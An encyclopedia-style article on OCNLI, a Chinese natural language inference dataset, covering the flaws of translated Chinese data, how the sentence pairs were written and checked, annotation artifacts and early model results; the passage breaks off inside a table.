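# OCNLI: the Original Chinese Natural Language Inference dataset

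## Chinese inference data before 2020 and the problems with translation

OCNLI (Original Chinese Natural Language Inference) is a dataset of about 56,000 pairs of Chinese sentences for training and testing language models. Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) presented it as the first large Chinese inference dataset that did not rely on translation. Large Chinese inference datasets already existed, some several times bigger, but all had been translated from English.

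### The task

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is true, false or undetermined given another sentence, the premise. The labels for these three answers are entailment, contradiction and neutral.

In one OCNLI premise, taken from a telephone call, the speaker says "it's Saturday today in our place". The hypothesis is "It was Sunday yesterday", and all five people who labelled the pair chose contradiction. "It was Friday yesterday" would have been an entailment, and "We are going out tonight" would have been neutral.

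"Must" and "cannot" are looser here than in logic. People who write and label such pairs use common sense and assume that both sentences describe the same situation. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking, and neutral if they could describe different ones. The Saturday pair needs the same assumption, because its sentences don't conflict if the two speakers are talking in different weeks.

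Researchers took up natural language inference (NLI) because it isolates understanding from other skills. A system that answers questions or translates has to understand text and also search or compose it, so the cause of a failure is hard to trace. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) argued that the only hard machine-learning problem in NLI is representing what sentences mean.

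### The English datasets

Until 2015 the main hand-labelled collections came from a series of contests called Recognizing Textual Entailment, and each held fewer than a thousand examples, far too few to train a neural network. Bowman and colleagues built a larger collection, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), by having people write the hypotheses. They showed online workers a photo caption, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" as the true one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs.

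This method is cheap because workers need no training in linguistics. They write each sentence to fit an assigned label, so every pair is already labelled and the three labels are equally common. Checking the labels is also inexpensive. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases. SNLI was about a hundred times larger than earlier collections of comparable quality, and it allowed a neural network to compete at the task for the first time.

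Photo captions are a narrow kind of English that seldom involves time, belief or obligation, and by 2017 the best models were within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with premises from ten kinds of text, including government reports, fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus, MNLI, has about 433,000 pairs. Annotators agreed on its labels about as often as on SNLI's, but a model that scored 86.7% on SNLI scored only about 72% on MNLI when trained on MNLI. MNLI became part of GLUE, the standard suite of English language-understanding tests, and researchers used pairs from both datasets to train general-purpose sentence representations.

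In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, and separately Adam Poliak and colleagues, found that this method produces hypotheses that are often enough on their own to predict the label, because people asked to write a false sentence tend to use words like "not" and "never". In Gururangan's experiments, a model given only the hypothesis labeled about 53% of MNLI correctly, while guessing would get about a third.

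### What Chinese had

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) produced the Chinese counterpart to these datasets as part of *XNLI*, which was built to test whether a model trained on English inference data could do the task in other languages. They collected 7,500 new English pairs by MNLI's procedure, 2,500 for development and 5,000 for testing, and hired translators to put them into 14 languages, including Chinese. The translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, so that nothing from the premise would leak into the hypothesis. Nobody relabelled the Chinese pairs, which kept the labels of the English originals.

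XNLI also has a Chinese training set. Conneau and colleagues made it for one of their baselines by machine-translating MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, and they later released it. Humans translated only the much smaller evaluation set.

XNLI was translated so that every language would have the same content. A gap between a model's French and Chinese scores therefore cannot come from one set of writers having invented harder sentences. A dataset written from scratch in Chinese does not allow that comparison. The XNLI paper also acknowledges that translated data does not capture cultural differences between languages. This limitation is tolerable in a test of transfer from English, but it matters more when people use XNLI as a test of Chinese, which they did because they had no alternative.

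CLUE (Chinese Language Understanding Evaluation), the main Chinese benchmark, collects Chinese language tasks and ranks models on a public leaderboard. It began in 2019 as ChineseGLUE, with XNLI as its inference task (Synced, 2019). In *CLUE*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) describe the project as entirely community-driven and thank several companies for support, including Alibaba Cloud. The group still ranks models, and TechWeb's *最新中文大模型排名出炉！Kimi拿下国内第一，Gemini登顶总榜* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first in the November 2026 results of the group's SuperCLUE benchmark.

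CLUE's first version replaced XNLI with CMNLI, a different machine translation of MNLI. CLUE's documentation from early 2020 lists 391,782 training pairs, 12,426 development pairs and 13,880 test pairs for CMNLI. The evaluation sets combined those of XNLI and MNLI, so a model's score depended partly on how well it handled machine-translated Chinese. The best model on that leaderboard reached 83%.

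The lack of original Chinese data also kept researchers from using newer methods to collect it. For Adversarial NLI, an English dataset published in 2020, writers tried to fool a model as they worked. This method needs a model that already does the task reasonably well, and Hu and colleagues ruled it out for Chinese because there was no high-quality Chinese data to train one on.

### What goes wrong in translation

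Some translated sentences are wrong or meaningless. Hu and colleagues quote a premise from XNLI's Chinese development set that translates back into English as "run Slient, run Deep, run answer". The misspelled "Slient" and "Deep" appear in Roman letters in the Chinese text, and the verb for "run" means to run a machine or a program. The hypothesis is "secretly escape", and no label makes sense for the pair.

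A less obvious mistranslation can also make a label wrong. The dataset's documentation, CLUE benchmark's *OCNLI* (2020), lists several more bad pairs from XNLI. In one, the premise concerns a CIA official who did not think it was his job to direct what should be done. The English hypothesis evidently said that the director thought it was entirely up to him, but the Chinese version calls him a 导演, a director of films or plays. The inherited label is contradiction, but a Chinese reader sees two different people and has no reason to think the sentences conflict. Translating the sentences separately makes this mistake easy, because whoever translated the hypothesis could not see which kind of director the premise was about.

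Conneau and colleagues found one such case. In English, "standing" entailed "upright", but the Chinese translator rendered "upright" as "sitting upright", which turned the entailment into a contradiction. They had trouble finding an example, and took this as a sign that such cases were rare.

Even a correct translation can be unnatural. Translationese is wording and syntax that a translator carries over from the source language but native writers would avoid. Hu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the Boston streets where Louisa May Alcott, Nathaniel Hawthorne and a boastful historian lived. The Chinese version puts Oliver Wendell Holmes's description of one of them, Beacon Street, into a long relative clause, a construction common in English that Chinese writers tend to avoid. It also translates the street's name as "Beacon Street street".

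The same sentence illustrates the paper's complaint about imported culture. Its people and places are all American, and most of the names are still in Roman letters. Other XNLI premises in the documentation describe the streets of Barcelona or list untranslated Indian legal terms such as "chaprasi" and "panchayat". The hypothesis paired with that list is that all the words are easy to understand.

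A mistranslation can make the label wrong, so that a model loses marks for reading the Chinese correctly. Translationese and foreign content mostly don't affect the label, but they can make a good score weaker evidence that a model understands Chinese. The hypothesis that Hawthorne lived on Main Street still contradicts the premise, which puts him on Pinckney Street, however clumsy the Chinese. A model could, however, get this pair right just by noticing that the street names, written in Roman letters, are different.

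Translation does not remove the words that give away the label either. Conneau and colleagues found a translation of "no", "not" or "never" among the two strongest cues for contradiction in every language they examined.

Hu and colleagues criticize automatic translation for producing wrong and unintelligible sentences, but both of their printed examples come from the part of XNLI that humans translated. Such sentences from paid translators reflect badly on XNLI, but they are only indirect evidence about the 392,000 machine-translated training pairs. Because the examples are hand-picked, they also cannot show how common the faults are in either part.

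### The relabelling test

To measure the problem, Hu and colleagues mixed 200 random pairs from XNLI's Chinese development set with 200 pairs from the portion of OCNLI that was written using MNLI's method, with one hypothesis per label. Five undergraduates who had written none of the OCNLI hypotheses labelled all 400 pairs. They could choose one of the three usual labels or mark a pair as "unrelated".

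| | XNLI, Chinese development set | OCNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Majority matched the existing label | 67.0% | 84.0% |
| All five annotators agreed | 41.0% | 57.5% |
| At least four agreed | 62.0% | 83.5% |
| At least three agreed | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Majority chose "unrelated" | 8.5% | 0% |
| Individual "unrelated" votes, out of 1,000 | 125 | 11 |
| Notes calling a pair incomprehensible | 22 | 4 |

The OCNLI paper also counts 867 XNLI pairs with more than ten Roman letters, which are very rare in everyday Chinese text. It gives this as 11.56% of the development set, but 867 is 11.56% of 7,500, the number of pairs in the development and test sets combined.

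Even with only 200 pairs, the gap is too wide to be explained by sampling chance. The 95% confidence intervals, about 60% to 74% for XNLI and about 79% to 89% for OCNLI, do not overlap.

The two sets of labels also came from different sources, which matters more. OCNLI's came from an earlier vote by Chinese students on the same Chinese sentences, so the new annotators were repeating a judgement that people much like them had already made. XNLI's came from workers who labelled American-English data. Some of the 33% mismatch may therefore reflect where different groups draw the line between "must be true" and "probably true", rather than translation errors. Conneau and colleagues had expected speakers of different languages to differ slightly in this way. The extra "unrelated" option may also have lowered XNLI's agreement, because a pair of unconnected sentences would ordinarily count as neutral.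 But even if all 17 pairs that the majority called unrelated had been neutral in English, counting them as matches would only raise XNLI's agreement to 75.5%.

The makers of OCNLI, a rival to XNLI, designed and ran the test, so they had an interest in the result. The main text of their paper compares XNLI's 67% with 88.2%, the lowest figure from OCNLI's own quality check. This comparison favors OCNLI because the writer's label counted as one of the five votes in the quality check. The fair comparison is with OCNLI's 84% from the mixed test.

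Still, neither inherited labels nor who wrote them down can explain why the five annotators agreed with each other much less often on the XNLI pairs. Conneau and colleagues, who made XNLI, had also asked two bilingual annotators to relabel 100 pairs each in English and in French. These annotators recovered the original label 85% of the time in English, about as often as the Chinese students did on OCNLI, and 83% of the time in French. The procedures differ too much for an exact comparison, but 67% for Chinese looks low beside both figures. Conneau and colleagues had used the French result to argue that translation preserved meaning, but they ran no such check on Chinese, where the result does not seem to hold.

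Hu and colleagues concluded that XNLI's development set was less suitable for validating Chinese models and left it out of their evaluation. In the final version of the CLUE paper, Xu and colleagues replaced CMNLI with OCNLI as the inference task, and they say they preferred OCNLI to XNLI because it was not translated. Their choice was not independent, since Hu, Richardson and two other members of the CLUE team also co-wrote the OCNLI paper.

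## How the sentence pairs were written and checked in 2020

Hu and colleagues kept the core of MNLI's method but changed who wrote the hypotheses and, for most of the dataset, how many each writer had to produce.

### Premises

The premises come from five kinds of text, ranging from formal to casual: the Chinese government's annual work reports, news, two contemporary novels (Liu Zhenyun's *Ground Covered with Chicken Feathers* and Wang Anyi's *Song of Everlasting Sorrow*), the television talk show *Behind the Headlines with Wentao*, and telephone calls. Hu and colleagues kept only sentences of 8 to 50 characters.

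Some of this material was already old in 2020. The news sentences come from *The Lancaster Corpus of Mandarin Chinese (LCMC)* (McEnery and Xiao, 2004), which contains texts from 1990 to 1993 and was offered free for non-profit research. About two thirds of its press texts are from collections of prize-winning news, and the rest are from the news agency Xinhua, according to Lancaster University's *LCMC*. The telephone sentences come from *CALLHOME Mandarin Chinese Transcripts* (Wheatley, 1996), a record of 120 unscripted calls between native speakers. All the callers were in North America, and most were calling family or close friends overseas (Zipperlen, 1996, *CALLHOME Mandarin Chinese Speech*).

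The premises were originally written in Chinese, but they are not always about China. Two of those printed in the paper, both from Chinese news texts, concern a conference in Bonn and the losses that Japan's Liberal Democratic Party was expecting in parliament.

Taking sentences out of context also produced some poor premises. One from a government report, 完善加工贸易政策体, breaks off in the middle of the word for "system". A telephone premise reads, in translation, "Er, yes, I may have (it), here." Its hypothesis is that someone else wants to borrow the thing, and all five votes were for neutral, as they would be for almost any hypothesis written for that premise. *Hai Hu 02-19-2020* (2020), a set of notes on a talk Hu gave during the project, lists bad telephone transcripts and confusing premises phrased as questions among the problems. Writers could mark a faulty premise with an "x".

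### The writers

Hu and colleagues hired 145 undergraduate and graduate students from several leading Chinese universities to write the hypotheses. All were native speakers majoring in Chinese or another language. They earned about 0.3 RMB (four US cents) per pair and wrote an average of 390 pairs each. No one wrote an excessive share, which reduces the risk that a model will learn one prolific writer's habits instead of the task.

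In their abstract, Hu and colleagues call the writers "native speakers specializing in linguistics" and say that the dataset does not rely on "non-expert annotation". This is generous, because students of Chinese or English don't necessarily study linguistics. The dataset's documentation describes the annotators more modestly as undergraduates "studying language-related subjects". "Educated native speakers" would be a more accurate description. Still, more is known about them than about MNLI's writers, because Williams and colleagues hired 387 people through a crowdsourcing platform and had no information about who they were.

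### Four ways of asking for hypotheses

The basic instructions followed MNLI's. The sample premise was that John won first prize in his company's swimming competition last year. Given this premise, it must be true that John can swim, and it might be true that he can do the butterfly. The instructions gave three sample contradictions: John has not swum before, John did not get a prize, and John's company only holds table tennis competitions. Two of the three use negation, a habit that Hu and colleagues wanted to discourage.

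The researchers collected SINGLE, the first part of the dataset, by asking writers for one hypothesis per label. They objected that this method lets people take the easiest route, and the easiest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it.

In the second part, MULTI, writers were asked for three hypotheses per label, or nine per premise. A writer who had already used the obvious contradiction had to think of another. The dataset marks the first, second and third hypotheses as easy, medium and hard based only on the order of writing, and nobody rated the difficulty of individual sentences.

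MULTI turned out to have more hypotheses that gave away their own label. Negators such as 没有 ("no" or "not") stood out in the contradictions. Hu and colleagues tried two remedies:

- In MULTIENCOURAGE, they told writers that they were looking for varied inferences and for contradictions without negators, and promised a bonus to those who delivered.
- In MULTICONSTRAINT, they allowed a negator in only one of the three contradictions. They checked the work at random, paid less for violations, and added examples of contradictions without negators from the data they already had.

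One MULTICONSTRAINT premise mentions young couples sitting face to face in a café. The writer contradicted it without using a negation word: "The man and the woman are sitting back-to-back."

| Part | Pairs | First hypotheses (easy) | Second (medium) | Third (hard) | Mean length of hypothesis, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINGLE | 11,986 | – | – | – | 10.9 |
| MULTI | 12,328 | 4,836 | 4,621 | 2,871 | 10.4 |
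| MULTIENCOURAGE | 16,584 | 6,263 | 6,092 | 4,229 | 12.2 |
| MULTICONSTRAINT | 15,627 | 5,668 | 5,599 | 4,360 | 12.0 |

Writers often stopped before the third hypothesis. MULTI has 59 third hypotheses for every 100 first ones, MULTIENCOURAGE has 68, and MULTICONSTRAINT has 77. Hypotheses also got longer once Hu and colleagues offered bonuses or checked the work, so these measures may have increased writers' effort as well as the variety of their hypotheses.

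In all four conditions, the instructions also ruled out hypotheses that overlapped with the premise by more than 70%. Models trained on English data tend to predict "entailment" when two sentences share most of their words, and the limit should make this shortcut less useful. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the limit had this effect, because doing so would have required new Chinese test sets.

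### Checking the labels

The dataset was part of Hu's doctoral work. Hu (2021), in *Symbolic and Neural Approaches to Natural Language Inference*, calls the collection procedure "superior to what has been done with English". The evidence does not support this for the quality of the labels, which are about as good as the English ones and, by one measure, worse.

To check the labels, Hu and colleagues drew 9,913 pairs, between 16% and 19% of each part, and had four more people label each one, as in SNLI. They picked these labellers from among the writers and paid them 0.2 RMB per pair. The writer's own label counted as one of five votes, and a label with at least three votes became the gold label. Pairs without a majority got a dash instead, and users should exclude them, according to the documentation.

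| | SNLI | MNLI | SINGLE | MULTI | MULTIENCOURAGE | MULTICONSTRAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three votes agreed | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| At least four agreed | – | – | 82.2% | 84.8% | 82.0% | 80.8% |
| All five agreed | 58.3% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 63.5% | 57.2% | 57.6% |
| Majority overturned the writer's label | 6.8% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.2% | 9.0% | 10.1% |

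The third row, which shows unanimous votes, is more informative than the top row, which Hu and colleagues emphasize, because chance alone often produces three matching votes out of five. Five people choosing among three labels can vote in 243 ways, and in 153 of them some label gets at least three votes. Random voting would therefore produce a majority 63% of the time, but a unanimous vote only about 1% of the time. Measured by unanimous votes, SINGLE and MULTI did slightly better than the English datasets, and the other two parts did about as well.

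About two pairs in five had at least one dissenting vote, and about one in six had only three votes for its gold label, the minimum. The café pair, for example, had three votes for contradiction and two for neutral. The dissenters may have thought that the man and woman in the hypothesis need not be one of the couples in the premise.

As the last row shows, the vote overturned the writer's label more often in OCNLI, in about 9% or 10% of pairs, compared with 6.8% in SNLI and 5.6% in MNLI. The new ways of asking for hypotheses can't be the main reason, because the rate was already 8.8% in SINGLE, which used MNLI's method. Perhaps the students wrote hypotheses that didn't fit the intended label more often than the writers of the English datasets did, or perhaps the labellers were stricter about what must be true. These rates give no evidence that language students produced cleaner labels than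 anonymous crowd workers.

The third hypotheses in MULTICONSTRAINT had the least certain labels. All five votes matched for 54.9% of them, compared with 60.8% of the first hypotheses, and the majority label differed from the writer's in 11.8% of cases, compared with 7.9%. If models do worse on these pairs, the uncertain labels may explain some of the difference.

Bowman and colleagues also reported agreement on each label in SNLI using Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction but 0.60 for neutral. Hu and colleagues did not publish agreement by label for OCNLI, so it is unclear whether agreement on neutral is also lower in Chinese.

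### Training, development and test sets

Hu and colleagues used the 6,000 relabelled pairs from MULTIENCOURAGE and MULTICONSTRAINT for evaluation, so the label of every evaluation pair had been put to a vote. They also thought this choice more realistic, because it makes contradictions without negation much more likely. They split the pairs into a development set and a test set of 3,000 each, both with roughly equal numbers of first, second and third hypotheses. All other pairs, including all of SINGLE and MULTI, became training data.

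In the training set, only the 3,913 relabelled pairs from SINGLE and MULTI have five votes. The other 46,500 or so have just the writer's label. If a vote would overturn these labels as often as it did in the relabelled pairs, more than 4,000 training labels are wrong by the standard used for the test set.

The exact size of the dataset is slightly unclear, because its four parts add up to 56,525 pairs but the paper's table gives a total of 56,486. The released data fit the table's total better. The copy of OCNLI in Xu and colleagues' CLUE benchmark on Hugging Face has 50,437 training pairs. That is 56,486 minus the 6,000 evaluation pairs and another 49, which is about how many of the relabelled training pairs had no majority label. The copy's development set has 2,950 pairs, probably because it leaves out pairs without a majority label.

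A more serious problem is that many premises appear in both the training and the evaluation data. Each premise in MULTIENCOURAGE and MULTICONSTRAINT came with up to nine hypotheses, and some went into evaluation while others stayed in training. In SNLI and MNLI, each premise appears in only one set. A repeated premise doesn't reveal the label, since writers produced hypotheses of all three kinds for it, but a model might still benefit from having seen it in training.

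To test whether shared premises affected accuracy, Hu and colleagues removed the roughly 20,000 training pairs whose premises also occur in the evaluation data, leaving 30,000. The test accuracy of their best model, a Chinese version of the language model RoBERTa, fell from 78.2% to 76.4%. They thought the smaller training set was a more likely cause than the loss of the shared premises. They did not report training on a random 30,000 pairs with the overlap left in, which would have tested this explanation directly.

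Other results in Hu and colleagues' documentation suggest that they were mostly right. The same model scored 73.6% when trained on 10,000 of the filtered pairs, so tripling the data to 30,000 added 2.8 points. If every tripling adds the same amount, going from 30,000 to 50,000 should add about 1.3 points. The actual gain was 1.8, and the difference is well within the variation between training runs.

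### Cost, format and licence

At the stated rates, writing 56,525 pairs would have cost about 17,000 RMB and relabelling about 7,900 RMB, for a total of roughly 25,000 RMB ($3,500) before any bonuses or deductions. The CLUE group and a doctoral research grant from Indiana University paid for the project.

The public files are in JSON, a plain-text data format. Each entry gives the premise, the hypothesis, the gold label, the five votes where they exist, the kind of text, the order of writing and an identifier for the premise. In one entry from a novel, the premise describes someone wrapped in a factory-issued padded coat, with their hands tucked into the sleeves. The hypothesis is that the person is wearing at least one piece of clothing, and all five votes are for entailment.

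Besides the full training set and the filtered one, Hu and colleagues released samples of 10,000 and 3,000 pairs for research on training with little data. They published the test sentences without labels, so researchers must submit their model's answers to the CLUE leaderboard to get a test score. The Hugging Face copy has only the two sentences, the label and a serial number for each pair, so its users cannot see how much annotators disagreed about a label.

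OCNLI is licensed under Creative Commons BY-NC 2.0, which allows reuse with credit but not for commercial purposes. ELRA, which distributes the corpus the news premises came from, gave permission to use them. The Hugging Face page for Xu and colleagues' benchmark lists the licence as "unknown", so a company that downloads OCNLI there may not learn that commercial use is prohibited.

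## What the first experiments found in 2020

Hu and colleagues trained five models on OCNLI and scored them on its 3,000 test pairs. All five are long out of date, so their scores are useful mainly as evidence about the dataset.

### Model scores and the human baseline

Three of the models were older designs trained from scratch. CBOW adds up numerical representations of the characters in each sentence and ignores their order. A BiLSTM processes each sentence in both directions, and ESIM also compares the two sentences piece by piece. The other two models, BERT and RoBERTa, had already been trained on unlabelled Chinese text, about 0.4 billion tokens for BERT and 5.4 billion for RoBERTa. Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned both by training them further on OCNLI's labelled pairs.

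| | Accuracy on the OCNLI test set |
|---|---|
| Always answering "neutral", the most common label | 38.1% |
| CBOW | 55.7% |
| BiLSTM | 59.2% |
| ESIM | 59.8% |
| BERT | 72.2% |
| RoBERTa | 78.2% |
| Five linguistics PhDs, majority vote on 300 pairs | 89.3% |
| Five undergraduates, majority vote on 300 pairs | 90.3% |

The paper's main result is the 12-point gap between RoBERTa and the undergraduates. To measure human performance, Hu and colleagues followed a method that Nangia and Bowman (2019) had used for the English GLUE tests in *Human vs. Muppet*. Five students who had not helped make the dataset read the instructions, labelled 20 practice pairs and saw the answers with explanations. They then labelled 300 random test pairs, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. Hu and colleagues labelled the two pairs without a majority as neutral.

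With only 300 pairs, the sampling error is about 3 points either way, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain. The PhDs scored just three pairs lower than the undergraduates. They voted unanimously more often (61% of pairs against 55%) but matched the gold labels no better, which suggests that most of the 10% of mismatches comes from debatable labels rather than careless reading.

A panel's vote also overstates how well one person would do, because voting cancels out individual mistakes. In the relabelling of the two parts that supplied the test set, individual labels matched the gold label about 87% of the time. This figure is also too high, since each of those labels had counted towards the gold label. The published vote counts imply that any two of the five labels matched only about 78% of the time. A newcomer working alone would probably score between 78% and 87%, so RoBERTa may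 have been only a few points behind a typical annotator.

Whether a model outscores humans can depend on how the human score is calculated, as another CLUE task shows. Xu and colleagues had three people sort app descriptions into 119 categories. Their average score was 61.3%, and their majority vote scored 66.0%. The best model scored 63.0%, above the average but below the majority vote.

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) also criticize human baselines because people usually label a small sample while models take the whole test. OCNLI's panel saw a tenth of the test set. But the comparison can also be unfair to people, because models can pick up accidental patterns in the training data that people have no chance to learn. OCNLI's panel had 20 examples, while RoBERTa had 50,000.

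### Why the gap was smaller in English

On MNLI, Nangia and Bowman's annotators scored 92.0% and 92.8% on the two halves of the test, close to the human score on OCNLI. English RoBERTa reached 90.4%, about 2 points lower. Hu and colleagues took the much larger gap between humans and models on OCNLI as evidence that the dataset is difficult.

MNLI has nearly eight times as much training data as OCNLI, but this explains only a few points of the difference in scores. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020), RoBERTa scored 87.5% on MNLI after training on 8,500 pairs. The Chinese RoBERTa scored 73.6% on OCNLI with 10,000. BERT depends more on the amount of training data than RoBERTa does. Nangia and Bowman found that its score on MNLI fell from about 86% to 76% when they trained it on 5,000 pairs.

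The Chinese model may have been weaker than the English one. It scored 81.2% on XNLI's Chinese pairs, while *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) reports 91.3% for English RoBERTa on the English originals. The questions should be the same in both languages. Bad translations account for some of the 10-point gap, but nobody has separated their effect from any difference between the models. The comparison with MNLI cannot show that OCNLI's pairs are harder than the English ones, because the models differ as well as the datasets.

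### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

The label of an English example can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone, so Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, recommended that makers of inference datasets always test a model given only the hypotheses. This test was still in use in 2026, when *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* included a hypothesis-only model as a baseline.

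Hu and colleagues ran the test by replacing every premise in the training and test data with the same meaningless word. RoBERTa still got 65.0% of the test pairs right, and BERT got 64.3%. Both scored higher than ESIM did with the real premises.

The paper compares these results with 62% for MNLI and 69% for SNLI and concludes that OCNLI has artifacts much like those of other datasets. The SNLI figure is not comparable, because Poliak and colleagues got it with an older, weaker model. That model scored about 55% on MNLI, where RoBERTa scores 62%, so RoBERTa would probably score above 69% on SNLI.

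The comparison with MNLI is fairer, but it makes OCNLI look slightly better than it is. RoBERTa reached 62.0% after training on all 393,000 MNLI pairs and 56.8% after training on 8,500, so with 50,000 pairs, as in OCNLI, it would presumably have scored between the two. OCNLI's hypotheses thus seem to contain more clues to the label than MNLI's do, although part of the difference arises because OCNLI's most common label accounts for a slightly larger share of its pairs.

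Adding the premise also raised RoBERTa's score less on OCNLI (13 points) than on MNLI (28 points). Much of its 78.2% on OCNLI could therefore have come from patterns in the hypotheses, and a model could reach a respectable score without much inference.

### The words that give labels away

To find the words responsible, Hu and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, had used it on the English datasets. The formula is

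PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

This is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the label's share among hypotheses containing the word divided by its share among all hypotheses. The word 任何 ("any") appears 472 times in OCNLI, and 439 of them, or 93%, are in contradictions. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, the ratio is 0.93 / 0.333, or 2.79, and its logarithm is 1.03, close to the published value of 1.02. A word found only in contradictions would score about 1.10, so 任何 is close to the maximum.

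The small discrepancy probably comes from smoothing, a correction that lowers the scores of rare words. With 229 contradictions out of 244, 从来 ("ever") has a slightly higher share than 任何 but a lower published value, 0.99. Like their English equivalents, both words occur mostly in negative sentences, so they largely mark negation.

Of the 254 uses of 至少 ("at least"), 225 are in pairs labeled entailment. In the padded-coat pair from the dataset's documentation, for example, the writer replaced the coat with "at least one piece of clothing" (至少一件衣服). Replacing a specific fact with a vaguer minimum is an easy way to write something that must be true. English writers did the same, and Gururangan and colleagues list "least" among SNLI's strongest cues for entailment.

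No single word accounts for much of the 65%. The word 任何 occurs in fewer than 1% of hypotheses. The most common of the listed cues, 没有 ("no" or "not"), occurs about 900 times in the 12,328 pairs of MULTI, and a fifth of those uses are not in contradictions. RoBERTa must therefore have combined many weaker signals.

Restricting negators changed the cues. The three strongest in each part of the dataset were:

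| Part | Strongest cues, with the share of uses that carry the label |
|---|---|
| SINGLE | 任何 "any" (contradiction, 97%); 没有 "no" (contradiction, 78%); 无关 "not related" (contradiction, 93%) |
| MULTI | 任何 "any" (contradiction, 94%); 没有 "no" (contradiction, 79%); 从来 "ever" (contradiction, 91%) |
| MULTIENCOURAGE | 任何 "any" (contradiction, 93%); 从来 "ever" (contradiction, 96%); 至少 "at least" (entailment, 89%) |
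| MULTICONSTRAINT | 至少 "at least" (entailment, 95%); 只有 "only" (contradiction, 83%); 只 "only" (contradiction, 74%) |

In MULTICONSTRAINT, two words for "only" replaced the words for negation in the top three. "Only" is a convenient substitute because a writer can use it to rule out everything else without a "not". Writers may also have picked it up from the instructions, where the sample contradiction was about a company that only holds table tennis competitions. Gururangan and colleagues suspected the same effect in SNLI, whose sample entailment contained "animals" and "outdoors", two words later found to be cues for entailment.

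Gururangan and colleagues had warned that removing one artifact can create another. Hu and colleagues did not publish hypothesis-only scores for each part, so it is unclear whether the limit on negators reduced artifacts overall. But the test set comes entirely from the two parts with measures against negation, and RoBERTa could still guess 65% of its labels from the hypothesis alone.

Bowman and colleagues had more success in English in their 2020 experiments, where they gave writers a copy of the premise to edit instead of an empty text box. RoBERTa's hypothesis-only score fell from 57.9% to 40.4%, not far above chance. But models trained on the edited data did worse on other language tasks than models trained on hypotheses written the usual way.

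### Whether the later conditions produced harder pairs

Hu and colleagues changed the writing instructions partly to get harder data. To check whether it was harder, they trained models on XNLI's Chinese training set, so that no part of OCNLI would have an advantage, and tested them on the relabelled pairs from each part.

| | SINGLE | MULTI | MULTIENCOURAGE | MULTICONSTRAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
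| BERT | 77.3% | 73.6% | 68.6% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa | 78.9% | 77.3% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| RoBERTa, first hypotheses (easy) | – | 77.2% | 72.8% | 73.5% |
| RoBERTa, second (medium) | – | 78.6% | 71.7% | 70.2% |
| RoBERTa, third (hard) | – | 76.2% | 69.4% | 68.7% |

RoBERTa scored 8 points lower on MULTICONSTRAINT than on SINGLE, and BERT scored more than 11 points lower. Individual human labels matched the gold label in 88.1% of SINGLE pairs and 86.7% of MULTICONSTRAINT pairs, a much smaller drop, so uncertain labels can explain only a small part of the models' decline.

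Asking writers for three hypotheses per label was the main innovation, but it barely changed RoBERTa's score. SINGLE and MULTI differ by 1.6 points, which is within sampling error for about 2,000 pairs each. The large drop, of 6 points, came between MULTI and MULTIENCOURAGE, when writers were first encouraged to write contradictions without negators.

This timing suggests that the models had been relying on negation. XNLI's training set inherits MNLI's negation cues, and a model trained on it can use them to label pairs correctly more often in SINGLE and MULTI than in the later parts. Artetxe and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests on English pairs with misleading negation words. A multilingual model trained on MNLI scored about 90% on ordinary English pairs but 61% on these. Training on a machine translation of MNLI into Finnish raised the lower score to 69%, which suggests that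 translation reduces the reliance on negation but doesn't remove it.

On this reading, the later pairs are harder mainly because they lack a shortcut. That is still an improvement, since a model has to understand both sentences to recognize a contradiction like the one about the couple sitting back-to-back. But it doesn't mean that the writers thought of more difficult inferences. Scores for each label would help to test this explanation, because the loss of negation cues should lower accuracy most on contradictions, but Hu and colleagues did not publish those scores.

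The evidence that third hypotheses are harder than first ones is weaker. RoBERTa's score fell by 4.8 points in MULTICONSTRAINT, 3.4 in MULTIENCOURAGE and only 1 in MULTI. Each figure comes from about 1,000 pairs or fewer, so only the largest drop is clearly more than chance. However, BERT's scores also fell in all three parts. In MULTICONSTRAINT, individual labels also matched the gold label less often, falling from 87.9% to 85.6%, so label uncertainty may account for up to half of RoBERTa's drop there.

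The third hypotheses were also no harder to label without the premise, so pushing writers past their first idea did not stop them from leaving clues. Given only the hypothesis, RoBERTa scored 65.5% on the hard test pairs and 64.0% on the easy ones.

### Training on original and translated Chinese

Hu and colleagues also compared OCNLI with XNLI as training data. They tested RoBERTa on OCNLI and on CLUE's diagnostic set, which contains 514 pairs that a separate group of Chinese linguists wrote to probe particular features of language.

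| Training data | Pairs | OCNLI test set | CLUE diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCNLI, small sample | 3,000 | 69.5% | – |
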